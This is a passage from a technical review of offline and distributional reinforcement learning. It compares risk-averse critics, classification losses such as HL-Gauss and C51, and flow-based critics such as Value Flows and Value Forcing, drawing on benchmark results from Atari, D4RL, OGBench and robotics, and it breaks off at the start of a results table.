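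The new method beat two earlier distributional methods, CODAC and ORAAC, on every robot, but so did plain TD3+BC, which ignores risk. Adding the risk objective to TD3+BC helped only on Walker2d. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that part of their advantage over CODAC and ORAAC comes from the underlying algorithm, and they suggest that noisy estimates of the lower quantiles are one reason their method sometimes lost to plain TD3+BC.

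### Risk aversion without a distributional critic

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion to handle missing data as well as chance. Their method, 1R2R, works like this:

1. Train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward from the recorded steps.
2. For a simulated state and action, draw several possible next states from the ensemble.
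3. Continue the simulation from one of the draws with the lowest predicted values.
4. Train an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on the simulated and recorded steps.

A draw can have a low value because the environment is random or because the networks disagree, and the agent learns to avoid both. Suppose the values of the next states vary by chance with standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' average predictions differ with standard deviation σ_E. If both follow bell curves, using the 10% CVaR lowers the action's value by

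1.755 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

As a side effect, this formula penalises missing data less where outcomes are noisy, which is also where a small dataset is least reliable. In a deterministic environment, disagreement of σ_E = 4 lowers the value by 7.0. If chance contributes σ_A = 20, the same disagreement lowers it by only a further 0.7.

1R2R applies risk aversion at every step, so it aims at dynamic CVaR, but Rigter and colleagues measured the CVaR of whole episodes. One task was to exchange currency before a deadline at a randomly changing rate, using data from a random policy:

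| Method | Mean | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 |
| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 |

On this task, a good average and a good worst case require different behaviour. The two successful risk-averse methods lowered the mean by about a quarter and more than doubled the CVaR. CODAC had the best CVaR, so a distributional critic can work well on such a task, but 1R2R came close with a scalar critic.

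The results were less favourable on simulated robots disturbed by random pushes. The table averages the published 10% CVaR scores over two robots and two strengths of push:

| Method | Medium and mixed data | Medium-expert data |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 37.0 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 33.4 | 36.5 |
| ORAAC | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| CQL | 34.2 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC | 32.5 | 58.5 |

CQL and TD3+BC use scalar critics to maximise the mean return, yet on the medium-expert data their worst episodes were far better than those of the risk-averse methods. However, Rigter and colleagues tuned both for CVaR by testing policies in the environment, which gives a scalar method some risk aversion but isn't possible for a truly offline learner.

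### Evidence from medicine and finance

There is little evidence from real applications, and none of these studies tested a policy on patients or on the road. The medical results come from a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. Rigter and colleagues measured a 10% CVaR of 53.9 for 1R2R, 35.8 for TD3+BC, 26.7 for CODAC and 0.5 for ORAAC. They suspect that an accurate return distribution is hard to learn from such noisy data. Moghimi and Ku found the same order for TD3+BC, CODAC and ORAAC, with scores of 37.3, 10.9 and 1.9, and their whole-episode method scored 43.7.

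Recent work has mostly added methods and theory. *RS-Diffuser* applies its CVaR objective only when it plans, so users can change how cautious it is without retraining the planner, but its tests also use benchmarks. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) concerns guarantees for a family of criteria that includes CVaR. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) concerns guarantees for a criterion that penalises risk at every step.

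Lim and Malik trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using a simulator fitted to ten large US companies' share prices from 2005 to 2015. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, their whole-episode method had a better CVaR than agents that maximised the mean or applied CVaR at each decision. But this was not offline learning, because the simulator could generate unlimited training data.

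Moghimi and Ku did learn offline, dividing money between US shares, gold and cash. They trained on the first 80% of daily prices from 2005 to 2024 and tested on the rest, in episodes of about three months. The scores are relative to the agent that produced the dataset:

| Method | Mean | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Distributional version, trained on the mean | 99.2 | 0.9 |
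| Distributional version, mostly trained on CVaR (ω = 0.2) | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| Distributional version, trained only on CVaR | 87.4 | 33.2 |

As in Risky PointMass, the distributional critic made almost no difference until the objective used the lower part of the distribution. The version trained only on CVaR was unstable, with a standard deviation of 40.6 between runs. Its largest fall from a peak was 24.5%, about the same as TD3+BC's. The version with ω = 0.2 had a largest fall of 15.3%. Moghimi and Ku give no score for a portfolio held entirely in cash, which would never have lost money.

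This is also an easier offline problem than medicine. Past prices show what any other portfolio would have earned, at least for an investor too small to move the market, whereas medical records don't show how a patient would have responded to another drug. Even so, the four years of test data contain only about 16 separate three-month periods, so the worst 20% is about three periods.

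## Do the gains come from the distribution or from the classification loss?

C51 differs from DQN in two ways. It passes a whole distribution back from each state to the one before, and it trains with cross-entropy, a classification loss, whereas DQN's loss compares single numbers. When C51 scores higher, either change could be the cause. A critic that keeps the classification loss but passes back only the mean can help separate their effects. On Atari, the best critic of this kind beat C51 both online and offline, so C51's advantage over DQN is weak evidence for modelling the distribution. On offline control benchmarks, the same loss helped one algorithm in mazes but sharply lowered the scores of two others on walking robots.

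### Early offline results on Atari

In the first results on recorded Atari play, Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN, a distributional critic, on the DQN Replay Dataset. It did much better than DQN did with its original optimiser, but most of the gap closed when they switched DQN to Adam, which QR-DQN already used. Their own method, REM, trains several Q-value estimates together through random weighted averages of them. It predicts only means, yet it did slightly better than QR-DQN.

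Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) later used C51 as part of scaled Q-learning, a method for training larger networks. They trained a single network, with up to 80 million parameters, to play 40 Atari games from recorded data. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) notes that such studies found C51's loss important for larger networks but did not isolate which part of the loss mattered.

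### Two-hot and HL-Gauss

Two-hot and HL-Gauss both convert DQN's scalar target, y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), into probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. As in C51, the network outputs a softmax distribution over the grid and is trained with cross-entropy, and the Q-value is the mean of this distribution.

Two-hot puts all the probability on the two grid points on either side of y. If these are z and z + Δ, their probabilities are

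p(z) = (z + Δ − y)/Δ and p(z + Δ) = (y − z)/Δ

The closer point gets more, so the mean is exactly y. (The formula printed in *Stop Regressing* has the two weights the wrong way round.)

HL-Gauss, which Imani and White proposed for ordinary regression, centres a bell curve on y. Each grid point gets the area under the curve within half a step of it:

pᵢ = Φ((zᵢ + Δ/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − Δ/2 − y)/σ)

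Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researcher chooses the width σ, usually 0.75 times the grid spacing, which spreads the probability over about six points. The width doesn't depend on how random the return is.

For example, suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The next state's Q-value is 5, so the scalar target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. On a grid from −5 to 15, the three methods produce these targets:

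| Method | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.016 | 0.196 | 0.492 | 0.266 | 0.030 |

All three have a mean of about 5.5, but only C51's target shows that the return will be either low or high. If the next state always gave a return of 5, C51's target would match two-hot's, and the other two targets would not change.

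A two-hot critic's output can still reflect some randomness, because the network fits the average of many targets. The risky action from earlier ends the episode, so its targets are the returns themselves, 20 or −70. If both values were on the grid, a two-hot critic would learn the correct distribution for that action. But one step earlier, its target would contain only the mean, while C51's would still contain both outcomes. Farebrother and colleagues note that two-hot is equivalent to a method other researchers had studied as "one-step" distributional reinforcement learning. Comparing two-hot with C51 therefore tests whether passing distributions back over many steps helps.

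### Four critics on Atari

Farebrother and colleagues compared squared error, two-hot, HL-Gauss and C51, all with the Adam optimiser. For the online test, agents played 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with five runs per game. For the offline test, agents trained with CQL's penalty on 10% of the DQN Replay Dataset for 17 games, with three runs per game.

HL-Gauss did best both online and offline, C51 came second, and both beat squared error. Online, HL-Gauss scored higher than squared error in about three quarters of the games, and at least 10% higher in half of them. The offline results appear only as learning curves, which show that performance with squared error declined with prolonged training, while HL-Gauss and C51 remained generally stable.

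Two-hot did worse than squared error online. Offline, it was more stable than squared error but did worse than the other two classification losses. The gains therefore depend on how the target is spread over the grid as well as on the switch to classification.

C51 may benefit from such spreading by accident. Repeated projections can give a perfectly predictable return a standard deviation of up to 1.4 on C51's usual grid, as calculated earlier. With the same range and number of bins, HL-Gauss adds a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Two-hot doesn't accumulate spread, because it reduces the next state's distribution to its mean before each update. So C51's lead over two-hot could come from smoother targets rather than from information about the return.

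In this comparison, C51 and two-hot used a learning rate four times as high as the squared-error agent's, so the loss was not the only difference. The comparison also leaves out QR-DQN and IQN, which don't train with cross-entropy. A classification loss therefore can't explain their gains, although their quantile losses also differ from squared error in how they treat outliers.

Tests with larger networks support the same conclusion. Farebrother and colleagues repeated the 40-game experiment from scaled Q-learning with HL-Gauss in place of C51 and the rest of the recipe unchanged. With the largest network, HL-Gauss scored about 45% higher than the best previous result. Squared-error critics typically stopped improving beyond the smallest of the three network sizes. This is direct evidence that the recipe doesn't need the return distribution, though each configuration was run only once.

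Two further offline tests compared HL-Gauss only with squared error. One trained a language model with 125 million parameters on mediocre games of Wordle, and HL-Gauss did about 40% better. The other trained a simulated robot arm to lift 17 kitchen objects, using 500,000 recorded successes and failures, and HL-Gauss reached 67% higher peak performance. HL-Gauss achieved these gains without modelling the return's randomness beyond a single step.

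### Why the loss might matter

The gains could come from the softmax, which keeps every Q-value within the range of the grid. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by giving the squared-error critic the same softmax output. This brought no substantial gain online or offline, so most of the benefit must come from the cross-entropy loss.

The slopes of the two losses suggest a reason. For the network's raw output at grid point i, the slope of the cross-entropy is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, the predicted probability minus the target probability. With squared error, the slope is

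2(Q − y) × p̂ᵢ(zᵢ − Q)

Suppose the network puts almost all its probability on a return of 0, but the target is 10. The cross-entropy slope is then close to 1 at the point 0 and close to −1 at the point 10, so the network receives a strong correction. The squared-error slope is almost zero at every point, because zᵢ − Q ≈ 0 at the point 0 and p̂ᵢ ≈ 0 at all the others.

Another test, on 13 games, varied the width of the bell curve (σ) and the number of grid points, between 21 and 201. Many widths beat two-hot. The best σ, measured in units of return, stayed about the same whatever the number of grid points. If smoothing only prevented overconfidence in individual bins, the best σ would probably have depended on bin size. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that HL-Gauss also benefits from treating nearby returns as similar.

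In the first of two experiments on noise, the researchers added a random number between 0 and η to every recorded reward, with η as high as 1, and trained offline. As η grew, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. But the added numbers were never negative, so they made the targets larger as well as noisier. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, they add an average of 0.5 to each reward and up to 50 to the discounted return of a long game.

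The second experiment, which is easier to interpret, turned off the randomly repeated actions and compared the critics online on all 60 games. HL-Gauss and squared error then did about equally well, and both beat C51. (A caption in the paper reverses the effect, but the text and the main results agree on this version.) HL-Gauss and C51 therefore beat squared error only when actions were randomly repeated. HL-Gauss did so without passing return distributions back, so resistance to noisy targets is a simpler explanation than knowledge of the distribution.

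Changing targets also seem to matter. During Q-learning, the best next action keeps changing, and the targets change with it. The researchers compared this with offline SARSA, which always uses the next action in the dataset and so evaluates the fixed behaviour policy. With SARSA, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. They attribute this to the steadier targets, but SARSA also never uses the critic's value for an out-of-distribution action. Some of the advantage could therefore come from handling overestimates better. The softmax test shows that bounding the range of Q-values is not enough to produce the advantage.

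A separate experiment tested changing targets without reinforcement learning. A network learned to predict numbers from photographs, and every 5,000 training steps the researchers drew a new set of targets whose average was 8 higher than that of the previous set. Over 30 runs, the squared-error network became slower at fitting each new set, while the two-hot and HL-Gauss networks handled the changes much better.

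*Stop Regressing* also tested whether classification produces better features. It froze all but the last layer of networks trained online on Atari, then trained a new linear layer from scratch to play the games. HL-Gauss networks gave the best results. Better features are one proposed benefit of predicting the full distribution, but this result shows that they don't require C51's targets.

### The same change on D4RL

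Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in three offline algorithms. Each has a different safeguard against unseen actions:

- ReBRAC penalises actions according to their squared distance from the recorded ones.
- IQL trains only on recorded actions. The researchers changed the loss of its critic but kept the expectile loss for V(s).
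- LB-SAC trains several critics and uses the lowest of their predictions in the target, so it is pessimistic where they disagree.

They used 101 bins and set the range from the lowest and highest discounted returns in each dataset. The table shows average scores over ten runs, or four for LB-SAC. The last two columns show what happened when they retuned either the algorithm's own settings or the number of bins and the width of the bell curve:

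| Tasks | Algorithm | Squared error | HL-Gauss | Algorithm retuned | Bins retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | ReBRAC | 81.2 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 74.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 70.9 |
| Locomotion | LB-SAC | 74.9 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| AntMaze | ReBRAC | 76.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 60.8 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| AntMaze | LB-SAC | 3.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
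| Adroit (robot hand) | ReBRAC | 58.6 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 59.0 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | IQL | 37.1 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | LB-SAC | 31.6 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 20.9 |

Some of these averages depend on a few datasets. About two thirds of LB-SAC's drop on locomotion came from Hopper. On Hopper-Medium, its score fell from 90.0 to 7.9. IQL's entire gain on Adroit came from two datasets in which the hand turns a pen.

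ReBRAC gained most in the largest mazes. Its score on the large "play" dataset rose from 60.4 to 85.9, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 26.1 to 6.3. With squared error, ReBRAC's Q-values sometimes diverged on these tasks, and the classification loss reduced this problem. But the HL-Gauss runs also used larger batches, and the squared-error scores came from an earlier paper. The researchers say divergence had previously ruled out larger batches, so the new loss may have helped indirectly by making them possible, but the size of its direct effect is unclear.

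Tarasov and colleagues suggest that ReBRAC tolerates the change because its main safeguard acts on the policy. IQL and LB-SAC rely more on the critic, so a new critic loss can disrupt their safeguards. In LB-SAC, for example, pessimism depends on how much the critics' predictions differ. If a bounded softmax output makes those predictions more alike for unseen actions, LB-SAC becomes less pessimistic about those actions. In AntMaze, IQL's critic became more optimistic with the new loss, but Tarasov and colleagues found no consistent relation between its optimism and its score.

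The choice of range may have caused some of the drop in performance. On HalfCheetah-Random, where the data comes from random actions, ReBRAC fell from 29.5 to 13.4, LB-SAC from 28.2 to 10.0 and IQL from 18.9 to 1.9. The grid ended at the highest return in the dataset, so a critic could not represent the higher returns of a policy that improves greatly on random behaviour. In further tests, widening the range often helped, especially when both ends were extended, although narrowing it sometimes helped too.

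Retuning the bins recovered most of the performance IQL had lost on locomotion but almost none of it in AntMaze. The researchers then tuned the range, the number of bins and one of IQL's own settings together. After 18 configurations, IQL's expected best score in AntMaze was 41.0, compared with 17.3 when they tuned only IQL's own settings and 30.7 with squared error. These scores aren't comparable with the averages in the table. All this tuning used test runs in the environment, so someone with only a fixed dataset could not repeat it.

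Classification also showed no consistent advantage when layers were added to the simple networks common in offline control. Tarasov and colleagues suspect that this is because these networks lack the shortcut connections in the larger networks where Farebrother and colleagues found benefits.

ReBRAC's unchanged average on locomotion fits the Atari results, since the locomotion tasks are almost deterministic and HL-Gauss had no advantage in deterministic games. However, none of the D4RL tests included C51, so they test only the effect of the loss. *Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared C51 with a scalar critic on the newer OGBench benchmark, where both chose among candidate actions from the same kind of imitation policy. It did not include an HL-Gauss critic, so any difference could come from the loss or from the distribution. It did include a scalar version of a flow-based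 critic, which allows a similar test for flow-based critics.

### Categorical value functions in robotics

Robot-learning systems now use categorical value functions, but often only for their means. One example is π∗0.6, a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train its value function on recorded returns, without bootstrapping. The robot loses 1 point per step until it succeeds and a large number if it fails. They scale these returns to between −1 and 0, divide them into 201 bins, and train the network with cross-entropy to predict the correct bin.

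The network therefore learns a real return distribution, for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. But the next stage uses only its mean, to calculate how much an action improved the robot's prospects:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(N steps later) − V(now)

The policy learns from all the data, with each action labelled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. At run time, it receives the label for good actions. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of ending with a return of −0.1 and a 10% chance of failing with −1. Its mean return, V, is −0.19. A robot that always succeeds slowly, with a return of −0.19, has the same V. The policy's training treats the two situations alike, although the value function predicts a different return distribution for each.

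The complete method more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry. Amin and colleagues compare it with earlier stages of training and with two other ways of extracting a policy. None of these baselines replaces the value function's loss with squared error, so the results don't show how much classification contributed.

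*Value as Memory* (2026) describes another robot value function that predicts a distribution but supplies only the mean. It first trains on targets like those of HL-Gauss, each a bell curve centred on the fraction of a successful demonstration completed so far. It then adapts through bootstrapping, with a reward of 1 for success.

Distributional Implicit Value Learning (DIVL) does use the spread, but not the spread of returns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, developed it for a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. It is a variant of IQL with two parts:

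1. A scalar critic predicts Q(s,a) and trains with squared error.
2. A second network predicts how the critic's Q-values vary across the recorded actions in each state. It uses 201 bins, two-hot targets and cross-entropy.

The target for the critic is

y = r + γᴴ × (the τ-quantile of the second network's distribution at the next state)

where H is the number of steps in the short sequence of movements that the robot carries out at a time, and r is the discounted reward during it. A higher τ makes the target more optimistic.

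If the safe and risky actions are equally common in the data and the critic is accurate, the second network assigns a probability of one half to each of the values 10 and 11. The possible loss of 70 does not appear in this distribution because the critic has already averaged over outcomes. The paper describes DIVL as preserving the return distribution, including rare successes, but the paper's equations define a distribution over actions.

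DIVL also uses this distribution to choose τ. It lowers τ when the distribution has a high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many bins:

τ = τ_base − α × entropy, kept within fixed limits

Entropy is a crude measure of uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the distance between bins. If every recorded action has the same value, halfway between two grid points, the two-hot targets have the same entropy as they would if half the actions had a very low value and half a very high one.

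Wang and colleagues replaced DIVL with ordinary expectile regression and kept the other components fixed. After offline training, the average score on four long tasks, such as making tea, was 0.79 with DIVL and 0.72 without it. On four shorter shop-restocking tasks, the scores were 0.97 and 0.96. After further training on the robots, the gap on the long tasks widened, with scores of 0.91 with DIVL and 0.78 without it.

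Fixing τ at 0.52, its average value during training, lowered DIVL's offline score over all eight tasks from 0.88 to 0.84. Expectile regression also averaged 0.84, though it did better on the short tasks and worse on the long ones. This suggests that DIVL's average offline gain depended on adjusting τ from state to state. It also fits a proof by Wang and colleagues that, for a fixed τ, fitting the distribution and reading off a quantile has the same optimum as learning that quantile directly.

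Zheng and colleagues later compared DIVL's predictions with actual returns from one state in each of four OGBench domains, and found the predicted distributions shifted or too narrow. Nothing in DIVL's equations makes its predictions match the spread of those returns. DIVL can't be relied on to estimate the chance of a large loss, even though it is called distributional and uses more than the mean.

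## Do flow-based critics gain from modelling the distribution?

Flow-based critics turn random noise into samples of the return, so their predicted distributions can take any shape instead of fitting a grid or a set of quantiles. Since 2025 they have beaten many earlier critics on OGBench. But the same kind of network can instead learn just the mean return, and when researchers changed only the target, the mean-only version did as well or better. Later work found that several distributional flow critics collapse towards a single return, which makes that result harder to interpret.

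### Turning noise into returns

Flow matching comes from generative modelling, where it turns noise into images and other data. A flow-based critic uses it to produce a single number. It draws a starting value z from a standard normal distribution, then moves it in K small steps as a time t runs from 0 to 1:

z ← z + v(z, t | s, a) / K

The network v, called the velocity, takes the current value, the time, the state and the action, and outputs how fast and in which direction the value should move. The value at t = 1 is one sample of the return. Different starting values give different samples, and their average is the Q-value.

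To train the velocity on a sampled return y, the algorithm draws noise z₀ and a random time t, and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + ty

This point lies on the straight path from z₀ to y, along which the velocity is always y − z₀. The loss is therefore

(v(z_t, t | s, a) − (y − z₀))²

Many such paths pass through the same point, and the loss is smallest when v is the average of their velocities. For the risky action from earlier, which returns 20 with probability 0.9 and −70 with probability 0.1, the average velocity at t = 0 is 11 − z₀, so every sample first moves towards the mean of 11. By t = 0.1, the paths towards 20 are centred on 2 and those towards −70 on −7, and the samples start to separate. In one dimension the learned paths can't cross, so the lowest 10% of starting values end at −70 and the rest end at 20. The starting noise therefore plays the same role as the quantile level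 in IQN.

A recorded step doesn't include the full return, so the critic bootstraps. It draws a next action, runs a slowly updated copy of itself from fresh noise to get a next return z′, and uses y = r + γz′ as the target for the flow's endpoint. In the earlier example, where a reward of 2 comes before the risky action and γ is 0.9, y is 20 or −61. FlowCritic (2025) trains only on this endpoint target.

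### Value Flows

Value Flows, which Dong and colleagues released in October 2025, also uses the next state's velocities as targets. It takes a next-state sample z′ that the flow has moved only up to time t, and trains the velocity at r + γz′ to match the next state's velocity at z′. A critic can satisfy this loss by setting every velocity to zero, and in early experiments training on it alone failed on some tasks. Dong and colleagues therefore added the endpoint loss as an anchor. On a puzzle task, choosing the endpoint loss's weight well multiplied the success rate by 2.6.

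Value Flows also gives more weight to transitions whose returns seem to vary more. It estimates this variation from the derivative d, the rate at which the final return changes with the starting noise:

weight = 0.5 + 1 / (1 + exp(c/|d|))

The constant c controls how quickly the weight rises with d. With c = 1, the weight is 0.50 for d = 0.1, 0.77 for d = 1 and 0.98 for d = 10. The idea is that noisy transitions need more detailed predictions and so should get more weight, whereas inverse-variance weighting would give them less. In tests on two tasks, a well-chosen c raised success by 60% on average.

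However, the derivative can be a poor measure of risk. With a perfectly learned flow for the risky action, a small change in the starting noise almost never changes the return, because nearly all noise values are far from the boundary between the two returns. The derivative is then about zero, so the risky action gets the same weight as a safe one.

The table shows average scores from the original paper. FQL and ReBRAC have scalar critics. The Adroit row averages 12 tasks and each of the others averages five:

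| Tasks | C51 | IQN | CODAC | FQL | ReBRAC | Value Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-double | 2 | 42 | 61 | 29 | 12 | 69 |
| Cube-triple | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Puzzle-3x3 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 87 |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 0 | 27 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 27 |
| Scene | 4 | 40 | 55 | 56 | 41 | 59 |
| D4RL Adroit | 48 | 50 | 52 | 52 | 59 | 50 |

Value Flows did best or tied for best on every OGBench row, but not on Adroit. Its largest lead was on puzzle-3x3, where its score also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 13. The cube, puzzle and scene tasks have deterministic dynamics, so the gains on them can't come from modelling randomness in the environment.

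Value Flows also differs from FQL in how it chooses actions, not only in its critic. It uses rejection sampling, drawing several actions from an imitation policy and taking the one with the highest Q-value. FQL instead trains an actor to output actions with high Q-values while staying close to an imitation policy. The choice of policy mattered on Adroit too, where Value Flows improved when Dong and colleagues gave it a simpler Gaussian policy. They acknowledge that the right method of extracting a policy might be needed to reveal the true benefit of learning the distribution.

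The Value Flows paper also compares the predicted return distributions on one scene task. C51's was noisy with several peaks, CODAC's collapsed to one peak, and Value Flows had a Wasserstein error about a third as large as the next best method's. However, the reference returns came from a separately trained FQL agent, so the test doesn't show how well each critic predicted the returns of its own policy.

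### The same network with a different target

In March 2026, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, tested whether the distribution was responsible for such gains. They started from floq, a flow-based critic that learns only the mean. For each recorded step, floq averages several samples of the next return before it builds the target:

y = r + γ × (average of the sampled next returns)

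In the example above, the target is about 11.9 instead of 20 or −61, and the critic learns to send all its starting noise there. The distributional version skips the averaging and uses a single sample, like FlowCritic. The researchers kept the same network, number of integration steps and range of starting noise. They compared the two on the default task in each of four OGBench environments:

| Environment | Success, mean target | Success, distributional target | Predicted variance, mean target | Predicted variance, distributional target |
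|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidMaze-large | 52% | 30% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| AntMaze-giant | 86% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cube-double | 72% | 72% | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| HumanoidMaze-medium | 94% | 94% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The distributional target never helped, and it reduced success in the two larger mazes. The two versions predicted similar mean returns, between −130 and −200, so a large shift in the average Q-value doesn't explain the lower success. Only the target was deliberately changed, so this is stronger evidence about its effect than a comparison between complete methods such as Value Flows and FQL.

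All four tasks have deterministic dynamics, so any true spread in the returns must come from the policy. Agrawalla and colleagues expected the returns to vary widely and took the distributional version's larger predicted variance as a sign that it was more accurate, but they didn't compare either version's predictions with the spread of measured returns. Even the largest predicted variance, 6.3, corresponds to a standard deviation of only 2.5 around a mean of about −130.

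### Why a flow might help without a distribution

Agrawalla and colleagues offer two explanations for floq's success. The first is that later integration steps can correct errors in earlier ones. Suppose the critic starts from 0 and takes four equal steps towards a target of 10. Floq trains the velocity at every value z and time t to point to the target, so it should be (10 − z)/(1 − t). If the first velocity is 18 instead of 10, the value moves to 4.5 instead of 2.5. The next velocity should then be (10 − 4.5)/0.75 ≈ 7.3, and if the remaining velocities are correct, the value still ends at 10. Only an error in the last step would remain uncorrected, and that step covers a quarter of the integration time.

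They prove a version of this for imperfect networks. If the velocity falls fast enough as z rises, specifically

∂v/∂z ≤ −c/(1 − t)

for some c between 0 and 1, then under further conditions on the network, the final error is at most proportional to K⁻ᶜ times the largest error in any velocity. With c = 0.5, taking four times as many steps halves the bound. A critic trained on the mean has good reason to satisfy this condition, since it must bring all its samples to one point. A distributional critic sometimes has to push neighbouring samples apart, such as those on either side of the boundary between 20 and −70. Agrawalla and colleagues suggest that distributional flows may therefore lose some of this ability to recover.

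The direct evidence for recovery is mixed. One test used an out-of-date copy of the network for the first part of the integration and the current one for the rest. When the out-of-date copy was used for the first quarter, success rose from 72% to 84% on cube-double and from 45% to 50% on a task where a four-legged robot plays football, but fell from 98% to 43% on HumanoidMaze-medium. Another test added random noise to the training targets, and floq's performance fell more slowly than FQL's.

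The second explanation is that a flow-based critic learns features that stay useful as the targets of Q-learning change, because it can adapt by changing how much each integration step contributes to the result. An ordinary critic has to keep rewriting its features to follow the targets, and may lose the ability to learn new features.

Agrawalla and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about linear critics. With the features fixed, training can still change a flow-based critic's predictions but not an ordinary critic's. This is almost true by construction, because in the theorem the ordinary critic has no parameters other than its features, while the flow-based critic also has parameters that rescale each step.

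Their experiments are more convincing. After 500,000 training steps, they froze all but the last two layers of each critic and continued training offline on four tasks. FQL's success rate fell to near zero on almost all of them. Floq recovered to about the level of an unfrozen critic on three tasks and remained competitive on the fourth. FQL also collapsed when they replaced its critic with a transformer or with a residual network, whose layers each add a correction to the previous result, much as integration steps do. A flow-based critic with a single integration step was more stable than FQL but less stable than the full version.

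The researchers also kept the integration but trained each step to predict the final value instead of a velocity. Performance fell to about the level of an ordinary critic, so extra computation and extra training targets alone do not explain floq's advantage. As with HL-Gauss, moving targets seem to matter. The size of floq's features followed a different pattern from FQL's during ordinary training, but not when both critics learned from SARSA targets or recorded returns.

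### Why earlier flow critics collapse

Zheng and colleagues responded in November 2026 with *Value Forcing*, which argues that earlier flow-based critics learned the distribution badly. The problem is clearest in Value Flows, which applies the ordinary distributional Bellman equation at every time t:

Z_t =ᴰ r + γZ′_t

Here Z_t is the distribution of samples that have moved as far as time t, and Z′_t is the corresponding distribution for the next state and action. For a fixed policy, the only solution to this equation is the true return distribution, so the samples would have to follow that distribution at every t, including t = 0, when they are still pure noise. If they did, they would not have to move, which explains why zero velocity satisfies the loss.

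Value Forcing uses a different equation:

Z_t =ᴰ tr + γZ′_t + (1 − t)√(1 − γ²) × N

where N is fresh standard normal noise. At t = 0 there is no reward term, and discounting reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to γ². The last term adds 1 − γ², which restores it to 1. At t = 1 the last term vanishes and the ordinary equation returns. Applying the equation repeatedly gives t times the full return plus (1 − t) times standard normal noise, which is exactly the mixture that flow matching needs.

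For example, the good outcome of the risky action has a return of 20, and halfway through the flow its samples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One step earlier, with a reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, the mean is 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The discounted noise contributes a variance of 0.2025 and the correction adds 0.0475, for a total of 0.25, so the standard deviation is again 0.5. This is the right distribution because the return from the earlier state is also 20.

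In October, Li and colleagues had independently found the same flaw at the start of Value Flows' path. On the puzzle-4x4 tasks, where the reward can be −16, Value Flows can train its starting velocities on values around −16, even though its samples start around 0. They also note that the next state's velocity should be multiplied by γ, because discounting shortens the distance each sample must travel.

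Other methods keep the starting noise correct in different ways. FlowCritic uses only the final return in its target. Path-coupled Bellman flows (PCBF) starts the paths for the current and next states from the same noise, and uses the critic's own prediction to reduce the variance of the sampled velocity. FlowIQN pairs low noise with low returns and high noise with high returns. Zheng and colleagues object that none of these methods makes the whole distribution satisfy a Bellman equation at intermediate times.

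To test the critics' predictions, the researchers picked one state from each of four OGBench domains and repeatedly ran a fixed data-collection policy from it. They trained each critic on 1,000 runs, using recorded next actions, and compared its predictions with the returns from another 1,000. Value Flows and FlowCritic concentrated their predictions in narrow peaks, and PCBF also missed much of the true spread. Value Forcing had the lowest Wasserstein error in all four cases. Its error was 81% lower than PCBF's on puzzle-4x4 and 89% lower on HumanoidMaze-giant. In two cases, it did almost as well as a flow trained directly on complete returns, which avoids bootstrapping errors.

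The test covered only four states and used a fixed policy, so it doesn't measure accuracy for the actions a learned policy would choose. A more accurate distribution also didn't guarantee a better policy. When Zheng and colleagues trained policies on HumanoidMaze-giant with the full dataset, Value Forcing succeeded 1% of the time, PCBF 3% and IQN 18%. On puzzle-4x4, an ordinary scalar critic already succeeded every time.

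### Results with less data

Zheng and colleagues then trained policies on 20 OGBench tasks, using between 10% and 100% of datasets with 100 million transitions. QC is a scalar critic. Like most of the others, including C51, it uses rejection sampling. The table shows average success rates over four runs:

| Critic | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
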